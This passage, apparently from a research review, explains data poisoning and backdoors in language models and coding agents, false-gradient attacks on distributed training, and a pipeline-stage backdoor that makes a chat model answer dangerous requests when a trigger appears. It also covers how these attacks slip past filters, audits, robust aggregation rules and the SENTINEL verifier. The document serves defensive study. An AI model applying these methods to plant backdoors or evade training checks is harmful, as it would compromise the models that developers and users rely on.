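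For a developer of very large models, it matters a great deal whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues estimate that the corpus for such a model contains 11 trillion tokens. If the share matters, an attacker who needs 0.1% must place 11 billion tokens. If the number matters, the same 100 million tokens would be enough, or 0.0009% of the corpus. Even that would be a lot to place. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, 500,000 poisoned documents would require comments on nearly 13 million pages. The best evidence so far suggests that the number matters rather than the share, at least for simple behaviours and models of up to 13 billion parameters. It would be prudent to assume that a bigger corpus gives no protection, and to treat the amount of poison needed for a harmful backdoor as unknown.

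### Why ordinary testing misses the backdoor

The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones, so a developer who looked only at scores would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the agents with declaration poison gave exactly the right command in 11.5% of test cases, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

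The post-trained agents also rarely produced the malicious command without the trigger. They never did so on 300 standard command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of tries on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tests. A tester might still detect the attack by running each request many times. In the worst case, about 1% of 1,000 requests produced the command at least once in 32 tries. But the tester would have to search 32,000 outputs and know what kind of command to look for.

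The poison is also hard to find by reading the training data. One poisoned document is a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentions in passing that a script at a certain path now runs the attacker's command as an installation step. Genuine notes mention installation commands too. A search for odd strings finds nothing when the trigger is an ordinary file path. A list of the poisoned paths wouldn't help much either, because after fine-tuning, the largest model responded to paths it had never seen almost as often (92.0%) as to those in the poison (92.2%).

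Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model has learned a conditional instruction. The model file contains no malicious software for a scanner to detect.

### What records, filters and audits can catch

A provenance record states where each piece of training data came from and when it entered the run. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes a best case in which the developer tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way, prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model for another, and audits the finished model. The note is mainly about future systems and secret loyalties, which are hidden goals that would make a model serve one person or group. The same measures also apply to simpler backdoors.

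Complete records make it hard for an employee or intruder to slip in a file that nobody knows about. They have to cover post-training sets as well, since the attacks that Minnich and colleagues describe enter there. However, they don't stop a poisoned web page that the developer's own crawler collected, because the record will correctly show that the page came from the web. They can still help later, when someone notices strange behaviour and the developer can search the exact text that the model learned from. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. A developer who hasn't kept the data can inspect only the model.

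Developers can also use records to decide which text to trust less when filtering. Graf and colleagues propose removing user comments before training, giving less weight to pages with open comment forms, and comparing snapshots of a page over time to flag newly added comments. These measures would make it harder to poison training data through comments, but they would not stop an attacker who sets up an ordinary-looking website and leaves it unchanged.

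Current filters remove a lot of poison without recognising it. In the test by Graf and colleagues, they discarded 94.5% of the pages whose planted comments had survived text extraction, but also 92.8% of those with natural comments. The filters assessed the quality of whole pages, and the planted comments did not significantly affect that assessment. A filter designed to find poison would have to miss almost nothing. If it caught 99% of poisoned documents, 250 of every 25,000 that reached it would still enter the corpus. It would also have to reject very few clean documents, because wrongly rejecting 1% of a billion would discard ten million.

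Another possible filter is a language model that rewrites web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish poison but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims that favour one brand over another. This suggests that the documents in the 250-document experiment would be easy to clean out, while declarations in fluent prose, which are more effective poison, would probably be much harder. Hu and colleagues added their declarations to an already filtered corpus, so it is unknown how many would have survived the filters. Some poison may not contain the trigger at all. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who made a model learn a response to particular prompts without including those prompts in its training data.

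Auditing the finished model is difficult because the auditor doesn't know the trigger. An auditor has practically no chance of guessing ten rare punctuation marks. The file-path trigger is more dangerous, but realistic testing is more likely to find it. The largest model responded to it about half the time on a single try, so an auditor could well set it off by giving the agent realistic set-up tasks with the names of likely target companies in the paths.

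Forethought proposes research contests in which one team plants a backdoor and another tries to find or remove it. The second team might plant ten triggers of its own, train the model to ignore them, and see whether the first team's unknown trigger stops working too. It might also look for unusual activity inside the model when a trigger is present. Attackers who could practise against such an audit would have a strong advantage, so companies may need to restrict who knows its details. The researcher making the proposal expects audits without data records to be insufficient against the most serious attacks, and suspects that frontier companies currently rely on audits alone. These are one person's judgements, which the contests could test.

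Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what the agent does once it is in use. The developer can run it in an isolated environment, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. None of these safeguards requires knowing the trigger, and a command that downloads and runs an unknown program is suspicious whatever prompted it. They would be much weaker against a coding agent that quietly writes a security flaw into the software it is editing, because there is no single command to block. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can teach an agent to do this, which they list as a particularly worrying open question.

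## What colluding workers can do with false gradients

A data poisoner can influence a gradient only through the training records used to compute it, but a lying worker can send any value. Suppose the five honest workers from the first section again report 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and a sixth worker sends −35. The average of the six reports is −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves from 3.0 to 3.5 instead of 2.9.

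A lying worker can make the average of n reports equal any number U by sending n × U minus the sum of the other reports. With six reports, a target of −5 and other reports that sum to 5, it sends 6 × (−5) − 5 = −35. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, used this calculation to prove that no fixed weighted sum of the gradients tolerates even one liar if every worker's report has nonzero weight.

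Their proof assumes that the liar can see the other workers' reports. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, showed that it doesn't need to. The server sends out new parameters at every step, and any worker can calculate the sum of the last gradients from the change. A liar can subtract its own contribution from that sum and cancel the rest one step later. They call such a worker a dictator client, because the finished model is almost the one it would have trained alone, differing only by the honest workers' contributions to the final step. Their analysis assumes that the server simply adds up the reports and includes every worker in every step.

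### Rules that resist one large lie

The obvious remedy is to replace the average with an aggregation rule that an extreme report can't shift far. The coordinate-wise median sorts the reported values for each coordinate of the gradient (the entry for one parameter) and takes the middle one. With six reports, it takes the midpoint of the middle two, 0.8 and 1.0, which is 0.9. The false report of −35 has the same effect on the median as a false report of 0.5 would.

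The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. With f set to 1, it drops −35 and 1.4, and the remaining four values average 0.9. The server must choose f in advance as an upper limit on the number of workers sending false gradients.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, compares whole gradients:

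1. The server measures the distance between every pair of gradients.
2. For each gradient, it finds the n − f − 2 closest others and adds up the squares of their distances. The sum is the gradient's score.
3. It uses the gradient with the lowest score for the update and discards all the others.

With six workers and f = 1, each report's score is the sum of its squared distances to the three closest other reports. The reports of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 each score 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.24. The two outer honest reports each score 0.56, and −35 scores about 3,845. Krum breaks ties by choosing the lowest worker number, so it returns 0.8 if the tied workers are numbered in increasing order of their reports.

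Two colluding workers can defeat a server that picks the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one sends −35 to pull the average of all seven reports down to −5, and the other sends −5. The average of a set of numbers always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server picks −5. Krum avoids this by counting only the distances from each report to its nearest neighbours. With f = 2, the report of −5 scores about 101 and the report of 1.0 still scores 0.24, so Krum does not pick −5.

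Krum uses only one gradient, so it wastes most of the honest workers' computation. MultiKrum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients. If it averages five of the six in this example, it recovers the honest average of 1.0.

| Rule | Result for the six reports | Most liars it allows among 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −5.0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | 49 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 49 |
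| Krum | 0.8 | 48 |
| MultiKrum | 1.0 | 48 |

### What a robust rule guarantees

A robust rule doesn't promise to identify the liars or to recover the honest average. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, state the usual guarantee as a limit on the error:

(distance from the rule's output to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest gradients from their own average)

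κ is the rule's robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. The inequality must hold for any reports and for any choice of which n − f workers are honest. If the honest gradients are identical, the right-hand side is zero and the rule must return their common value. The more they differ, the further the bound allows dishonest workers to shift the rule's output.

No rule can guarantee an output close to the honest average once half of the workers send false gradients. Suppose five honest workers report values from 0.6 to 1.4 and five malicious workers report values from 1,000.6 to 1,001.4. The server receives two groups with the same size and spread. The honest average could be 1 or 1,001, so any output is at least 500 away from one of these values. The malicious workers can widen the gap without limit. Only outside information, such as trusted data on which the server can test the updates,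 could show which group is honest.

A milder version of the same problem occurs when far fewer workers lie. Suppose eight of ten workers report 1.0, one reports 0 and one reports 2, and exactly one worker is lying. If the 0 is false, the honest average is 1.11. If the 2 is false, it is 0.89. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so its estimate will be off by at least 0.11 in one of them.

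This unavoidable error is why κ can't be zero. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues show in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) that κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, and the ten-worker example meets this lower bound exactly. With 100 workers, the lower bound is 0.125 for 10 liars, 0.5 for 25, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. A rule that formally tolerates 49 liars may therefore allow an error much larger than the honest workers' disagreement.

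Bareilles and colleagues also give a proof of this kind for MultiKrum, which practitioners had long preferred to Krum because it did better in tests. For 100 workers and 10 liars, their formulas put Krum's coefficient between about 1.2 and 6.6, and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6 if it averages 90 gradients. The ranges overlap, so they suggest but don't prove that MultiKrum is better in this case. Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof as the first for MultiKrum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already given a related guarantee for a slightly adapted version.

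### A large lie in one coordinate

Krum and similar rules measure only the overall distance between two gradients, so a big difference in one coordinate can look the same as tiny differences in all of them. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed how much this helps an attacker when a model has many parameters.

Suppose that a gradient has a million coordinates, and that honest workers' reports typically vary by 0.1 around the true value in each. Two honest gradients are then about 0.1 × √2 × √1,000,000 ≈ 141 apart. If a dishonest worker sends the true value in every coordinate except one, which it shifts by 100, its gradient is √(100² + 100²), or also about 141, from an honest one. One 100 in this calculation comes from the honest worker's variation across the million coordinates, and the other comes from the dishonest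 worker's shift.

The false gradient is therefore no farther from the others than an honest gradient is, even though it shifts one parameter's value by a thousand times the normal variation. Colluding workers can strengthen the attack by all sending the same false gradient. The distances between their copies are zero, which lowers their Krum scores and can make the false gradient look more typical than the honest ones.

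The shift that such a false gradient can introduce grows at least with the square root of the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the same calculation allows a shift of about 3,200. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that training with Krum can converge, or settle, on a useless model. This does not contradict the earlier proofs that such training converges.

They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a network with about 80,000 parameters, 30 honest workers and 27 attackers that sent false gradients only during the first 50 steps. With Krum, the model was still useless 950 steps later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 18 attackers among 39 workers reduced accuracy under Krum by a third. A rule that searched for the most tightly clustered group of gradients resisted the attack better in both tests, but it is impractical for larger numbers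 of workers. With 57 workers, 27 of them attackers, the server would have to compare about 14 million billion groups at each step, which would take more than five months at a billion groups per second.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Bulyan, which combines a distance-based rule with a check on every coordinate. With 39 workers and up to 9 liars, it works like this:

1. The server runs Krum, sets aside the gradient that it picks, and runs it again on the rest until it has selected n − 2f = 21 gradients.
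2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the 21 selected values and averages the n − 4f = 3 values closest to that median.

At most 9 of the 21 selected gradients are false, so the median of every coordinate lies between honest values. A value that a liar has shifted by 100 is far from the median, so Bulyan discards it. In the example with a million coordinates, Bulyan reduces how far a liar can shift a single coordinate from about 100 to roughly 0.1, the normal variation. In tests with 30 honest workers and 9 liars, models trained with Bulyan were as accurate as models trained on the average of only the honest gradients.

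Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f malicious ones, so it tolerates at most 24 among 100, half as many as Krum. It also slows training when nobody is attacking, unless each worker averages over a reasonably large batch of examples.

### Small lies within the honest range

Bulyan confines each coordinate to the range of honest values, but liars can still do damage inside that range. If two liars both send 0.6 alongside the earlier five honest reports from 0.6 to 1.4, the median falls from 1.0 to 0.8. No check on individual reports could catch this, because an honest worker also sent 0.6.

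The other rules do no better. With f = 2, the trimmed mean discards the two lowest and two highest reports and also returns 0.8. Krum returns 0.6 because it treats the three identical reports as the centre of the group. The plain average is 0.89, which is closer to the true value than any of these rules gets. Rules that discard extreme reports also discard honest ones, here 1.2 and 1.4, that would have offset the false ones.

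*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) turned this weakness into a general attack. All the colluding workers shift every coordinate of their reports by the same small multiple of the honest reports' standard deviation. Earlier researchers had assumed that a damaging report must be far from the honest ones.

How far colluding workers can shift a value depends on how many honest workers are even further out. If 24 of 50 workers collude, they need only two honest workers beyond them to form a majority of 26 and control the median. Baruch and colleagues calculated that the colluding workers could shift each value by 1.75 standard deviations. That seems too high, because they counted all 50 workers as possible outliers when only 26 are honest. Using 26 gives about 1.4. Their experiments used shifts of 1 or 1.5, so this hardly affects the results.

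If all workers draw data from the same source, colluding workers can estimate the average and spread of the honest workers' gradients from gradients computed on their own data, without seeing the honest reports.

On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the workers lying and a shift of one standard deviation, every rule did badly:

| Rule | Accuracy lost, relative to training without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
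| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

Krum does worst because it may use a colluding worker's gradient as the whole update. Bulyan is vulnerable because its selection step can increase the proportion of false gradients. In tests with 12 colluding workers among 51, their gradients could make up 12 of the 27 selected.

The same method can plant a backdoor while reducing ordinary accuracy much less. Baruch and colleagues used a bright square in the corner of an image as the trigger. When 12 of the 51 workers colluded on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 80.7% under the trimmed mean, 84.3% under Bulyan and 95.1% under Krum, but only 7.3% under plain averaging. Accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to between 51.9% and 55.6% under the three robust rules. A developer training a model for a new task, who doesn't know what accuracy to expect, might not notice the drop.

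Plain averaging is still unsafe despite these results. A single malicious worker can control the average by sending one large false gradient. In another test with a stronger setting, the backdoor worked on every triggered image under plain averaging. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one worker attack the average this way while the others send gradients that are only slightly false.

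### How small biases add up

Each worker computes its gradient on a random batch of examples, so honest reports scatter around the true value, and a shift of one standard deviation in a single step is indistinguishable from chance. But colluding workers always shift their reports in the same direction, so their errors add up over many steps while the honest errors cancel out.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that for any defence that doesn't track which worker sent what over time, there is a training problem on which colluding workers can cause an error that remains however long training continues. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all have this weakness because they use only the current step's gradients. The error is at least proportional to δσ², where δ is the fraction of workers that send false gradients and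 σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. This holds even if all the workers draw their data from the same source.

Their remedy is to have each worker send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum:

new momentum = (1 − β) × current gradient + β × previous momentum

With β = 0.99, momentum averages over roughly the last 100 steps. Suppose the true value is 1.0, honest reports are typically off by 0.3, and the colluding workers always send 0.8. In a single step, 0.8 is within the normal range of honest reports. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of steps averaged, so after 100 steps honest workers' averages are typically off by only 0.03. The colluding workers' average is still off by 0.2, almost seven times as much.

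Momentum alone doesn't expose liars, because they can report any momentum they like, so the server still has to apply a robust rule. But momentum forces the liars to stay within a much narrower range to pass as honest. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with worker momentum and a suitable robust rule reaches a solution as good as training without liars, although it takes longer. The more liars the developer expects, the more momentum the workers should use and the smaller the training steps should be.

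Momentum can be paired with centered clipping, a rule that starts from the previous step's result, limits how far each report can differ from it, and averages the limited reports. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the report of −35 counts as 0.5, and the average of the six reports is 0.92. Unlike Krum, centered clipping doesn't have to compare every pair of workers. However, the proof covers only up to 10% dishonest workers, and someone has to choose the limit.

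Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and tested four attacks. Five workers sent false gradients in three of the attacks, and 11 did in the other. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, especially against small, consistent errors, and centered clipping did best in almost all the tests.

This defence works only if the same workers lie throughout. If different workers could lie at each step, the lower limit on the error would apply to every method, even those with a memory. A Sybil attacker who keeps returning under new names would have a similar advantage, since a new identity has no history.

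### Honest workers with different data

Momentum averages out the randomness of batches, but it doesn't help when honest workers hold different data, because their gradients then differ in the same way at every step. Suppose the ten reports of 0, 1.0 and 2 in the earlier example came from workers estimating the average of their records, with the parameter at 3.0. Eight workers hold records that average 2.0. One of the other two reports as if its records averaged 3.0, the other as if they averaged 1.0, and one of them is lying. The correct estimate is 1.89 if the first is lying and 2.11 if the second is. A server that settles on 2.0 will be wrong by 0.11 however many steps it takes.

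Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that this problem can affect any training method. For each method, they constructed a case in which the squared length of the gradient, which would be zero at the best possible model, remains at least proportional to δζ². δ is again the share of liars, and ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ because of their data. More computation or training doesn't lower this limit. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) found a similar limit by constructing two training problems with different best solutions for which a robust rule can return the same result.

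Differing data also reduces the number of liars that any method can withstand. Allouah and colleagues describe the disagreement between honest workers with two numbers:

average squared difference from the honest average ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average gradient)²

G covers disagreement that remains even at the best model, when the average gradient is zero. B covers disagreement that is larger when the model is far from finished. They proved that no method can guarantee a useful result unless the share of liars is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that share, the final error can still be as large as

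(1 / 8μ) × f × G² / (n − (2 + B²) × f)

where μ describes how steeply the error rises away from the best model. If B is zero, the limit on the share of liars is the familiar one half. If B² is 2, it falls to a quarter, and if B² is 8, to a tenth.

In one experiment, ten honest workers each held images of a single handwritten digit, and between one and nine dishonest workers sent gradients with the sign reversed. Krum, the trimmed mean and two kinds of median all failed once more than a quarter of the workers were dishonest. A developer who relies on the usual limit of one half could therefore overestimate by a factor of two the share of dishonest workers a federated run can tolerate, though the honest workers' data in this experiment differed about as much as possible.

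Some aggregation rules fail when workers hold different data, even without an attacker. If ten workers report −1 and eleven report 1, the average is 0.05 but the median is 1. In the bucketing paper, 20 honest workers trained a digit classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The classifier reached 98.8% accuracy with plain averaging but only 80.4% with the median, because the median ignored the workers that held the rare digits.

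Attackers can exploit this without inventing any numbers. In a mimic attack, as Karimireddy and colleagues call it, all the attackers copy one honest worker's report. Each copy is a genuine report, so no filter can distinguish it from honest work, but the copied worker's data now count several times over. The researchers tested this with 5 attackers among 25 workers. In the tests where workers' data differed, each honest worker held only one or a few kinds of digit.

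| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, differing data | Differing data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients. In bucketing, the server randomly divides the gradients into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages differ less from one another than the individual gradients do, so the rule is less likely to discard an honest worker's unusual gradient. But one false gradient corrupts its group's average. With groups of two, 5 malicious workers among 25 can corrupt 5 of the 13 averages, which raises the corrupted share of the rule's inputs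 from 20% to 38%.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead, in which the server replaces each report with the average of the reports closest to it before applying a robust rule. Allouah and colleagues showed that this brings the final error close to the theoretical limit, though it tolerates slightly fewer lying workers than the theoretical maximum. The robust rules failed in their ten-digit experiment even though it already used mixing.

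Training is easier to defend when the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once. All honest gradients then shrink towards zero near the end of training, so G is zero and false reports stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the right solution in this case if the remaining disagreement is small enough. They consider it realistic for modern deep learning models to fit all the data, but this seems less realistic for pretraining a language model, which typically sees most of its text only a few times and never fits all of it.

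Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that this conflict is unavoidable. Participants join a shared training run to learn from data they lack, so a useful update has to differ from what they already know. A rule that accepts updates up to a certain distance also accepts manipulation of about the same size. A participant could instead test each update on its own data, but one with enough data to judge updates accurately has little to learn from the others. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that the remaining risk might be acceptable in advertising but not in medicine or self-driving cars.

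### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer training, each node (a participant's machine) exchanges models with its neighbours and combines them with its own. This removes the central server, but every node must then defend itself. In a network of 50 nodes, 5 malicious nodes make up only 10% of the total. But if three of them are among one node's four neighbours, that node combines three false models with two honest ones, including its own.

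It matters which nodes the attacker controls. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, found that researchers usually place malicious nodes at random or in arbitrary positions when they test a defence. They developed a score for how much a given set of malicious nodes contributes to the honest nodes' models, directly or through other nodes, over the whole training run. An attacker who knows how the nodes are connected can calculate this score without training anything.

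They tested six kinds of network with 50 nodes, 5 liars and 30 rounds of training on handwritten digits. Each node had four or five neighbours on average, and the honest nodes simply averaged the models that they received. The table compares random positions with positions chosen by the score, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Accuracy lost, random | Accuracy lost, chosen | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, chosen |
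|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense core, sparse edge | 13.1 points | 20.8 points | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| A few well-connected hubs | 14.1 points | 20.5 points | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Separate communities | 16.1 points | 21.3 points | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Links between nearby nodes | 15.2 points | 20.6 points | 32.3% | 48.9% |
| Ring of small groups | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Small groups, each linked to four others | 19.8 points | 20.8 points | 41.4% | 45.3% |

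The liars' position matters most in networks with a core or hubs, where backdoor success roughly tripled. It matters little where all nodes are in similar positions, and not at all with a central server, because every report reaches the whole system in one step. Honest nodes also passed the backdoor on to other honest nodes that had no lying neighbour. Gabrielli and Tolomei report that well-chosen positions remain effective when honest nodes use a robust rule. A test with randomly placed liars may therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

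Constantly changing the connections between nodes can take away the advantage that attackers get from their position in the network. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), each node contacts a random sample of the others instead of a fixed set of neighbours. Earlier robust methods generally needed a network in which nearly every node communicates with every other. With 1,000 nodes, that takes almost a million messages per round, compared with 15,000 if each node contacts 15 others. For the same amount of communication, random sampling was more robust than fixed networks.

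A node will sometimes contact too many malicious nodes by chance. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 nodes are malicious and each node contacts 15 others. The chance that at least 8 of the 15 are malicious, enough to match the number of honest models including the node's own, is only about 3 in 100,000. But 900 honest nodes draw 900,000 samples over 1,000 rounds, so this would happen about 25 times per run. If each node contacted 30 others, malicious models would outnumber honest ones less than once in 500 such runs, but this would require twice as much communication.

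## What a malicious node can do when language models are trained over the internet

Several projects now train language models on computers that outsiders connect over the internet. Some split the model into pipeline stages, so the aggregation rules in the previous section cover only part of what a node sends. In a small model, an attacker who controlled one stage was able to plant a backdoor.

### How large the open runs are

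The largest training run so far without a list of approved participants appears to be Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. According to the AI research newsletter Import AI (*ImportAI 449*, 2026), the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned now.

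About 20 peers took part, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre processors. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of such a peer at about $50 an hour, so few people could join even though anyone was allowed to. Pipeline runs are cheaper to join because each machine needs to hold only one stage of the model.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Who supplied the machines | What each participant held |
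|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (reported March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | The whole model |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8.6 billion | About 500 billion | Anyone, plus the organisers | One of 7 stages |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | Community contributors | One stage |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | The organisers | One of 16 stages |

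*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, to which 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, contributed computing power over 40 days. *What is Agora?*, by Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, lists the September run as a systems test. Orion-100B was also a test, and ran for about two days on rented machines. Its developers plan to admit strangers later. They had tried an open pipeline run with a 15-billion-parameter target model in June 2025, but Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks.

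### Why comparing gradients works badly in a pipeline

Robust aggregation rules compare gradients for the same parameters. In Covenant-72B, all peers send updates to the whole model, so a server could compare all of them. In a pipeline, only machines that hold the same stage compute gradients for the same parameters. Orion-100B had 48 machines but only three per stage. To tolerate one malicious machine, Krum needs at least five machines and Bulyan needs seven, so neither would work within such a stage. The median of three gradients can tolerate one malicious machine but not two, so two malicious machines out of 48 could control a stage if both were in it. A stage with only one machine has no other gradients to compare.

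Aggregation rules also don't apply to the activations and error signals that pass between stages. Even a perfect rule for aggregating gradients would miss a false activation, because honest machines in later stages would compute their gradients correctly from false inputs.

A second machine could repeat each calculation to check it. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that this would use half the available computing power. Checking a random sample uses less, but they found that some attacks damage the model within a few steps, before random checks are likely to detect them.

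### A backdoor planted through one stage

The first published attack on pipeline training, by Lu and colleagues (2024), was crude. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious machine reversed the signs of its activations and sent random noise in place of error signals. The damage is visible in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, but the loss doesn't show which machine caused it.

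Ersoy and colleagues designed a backdoor that hardly affects the loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on conversations about finance. They divided the model into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. The attacker could see activations but not the prompts or the model's answers, and it could not change the training data.

Before the shared run begins, the attacker trains its own copy of the public starting model to answer dangerous requests when a trigger word is present and to refuse them otherwise. It updates only the layers in its own stage. The difference between those layers' parameters before and after this training contains the backdoor. In the shared run, the attacker does its assigned work but also adds this difference to its stage's parameters, a little at a time.

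This succeeds because the attacker trained its layers to work with the other stages as they were in the public model. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only modestly, so those stages probably remain similar enough for the backdoor to function. The attacker's stage also keeps learning the finance task, and the examples the developer uses to measure the loss don't contain the trigger.

When the prompt contained the trigger, the attacked model gave safe answers to 6% of dangerous requests, compared with 80% for the clean model. The clean model still answered some dangerous requests, perhaps because fine-tuning on finance had weakened its refusals. The validation loss, which developers measure on examples held back from training, was almost the same with and without the attack. A complete record of the training data would not have revealed the attack either, because all the data was clean.

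Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases. The same safety training erased a version of the backdoor that the attacker had inserted all at once, so a developer who tests safety training on one backdoor can't assume that it removes others.

The experiment covered one small model and one dataset, with a single machine in each stage. If several machines held copies of the stage, plain averaging of their parameters would dilute the attacker's change but not remove it. The attacker also needs the complete starting model and has to know which layers it will receive. Both conditions are realistic when people fine-tune a public model together, but less so in pretraining, which starts from random parameters. The result therefore doesn't show that the same method would have worked on the Pluralis-8B run, which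 Avraham and colleagues designed so that no participant ever holds the full model.

### Checking the signals between stages

SENTINEL, the system that Dolatabadi and colleagues propose, puts trusted verifiers between the stages. Instead of repeating the work, a verifier checks whether each signal resembles what the stage has recently produced:

1. The verifier keeps a running average of the stage's activations and another of its error signals. These cover roughly the last ten and five steps.
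2. When a worker submits a signal, the verifier measures its distance from the running average in four ways. For example, it measures the average difference between the values and the share of values with the opposite sign.
3. It compares each distance with the usual spread of honest distances over the last 100 steps, and flags the worker if any of the four is unusually large.
4. It bans a worker at once for an extreme deviation, or after five smaller ones. A worker can clear a violation with 100 normal steps in a row.

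If a flagged signal has already reached later stages, the verifiers there ignore the strange results it causes, so that honest workers aren't blamed.

The verifier needs the running average to tell attackers from honest workers. In one test, attackers sent outdated activations. A verifier that compared each signal only with the other workers' current average caught every attacker, but 77% of the workers it flagged were honest, and the validation loss ended at 6.25 instead of about 3.82. With the running average, it caught every attacker and flagged no honest workers.

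Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged workers who are really malicious) and recall (the share of malicious workers who get flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores are above 90% according to the paper's introduction and above 85% according to its conclusion, but the individual results vary more than either figure suggests. The table shows some of these results for a 600-million-parameter model trained with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious.

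| False signal | F1 score | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations with all signs reversed | 100% | 3.82 | 4.11 |
| Error signals replaced by random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Error signals with noise in the normal range | 88% | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| Error signals with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
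| Error signals with 1% of signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model, but it missed every attacker who only changed the signs of error signals. One likely reason is that error signals from honest nodes scatter around zero, so a reversed one looks normal. SENTINEL was also slow to catch noise within the normal range. The version in the table took more than 200 steps on average.

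SENTINEL's F1 score was between 87% and 90% when attackers used a mixture of methods. The score fell to 80% with a 4-billion-parameter model, where SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model and outdated activations, it caught all the attackers, but five out of eight workers it flagged were honest. In an open run, mistakes like that would drive away the honest workers that the method relies on.

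Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an attack too small for SENTINEL to detect is also too small to do much harm. They prove that undetected attackers can shift the result of training only by an amount proportional to the detection threshold, and the small losses in the table fit this. But they measure harm by how well training converges, which can miss a backdoor. The finance experiment produced a model with a normal loss that answered 94% of dangerous requests when the trigger was present. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address.

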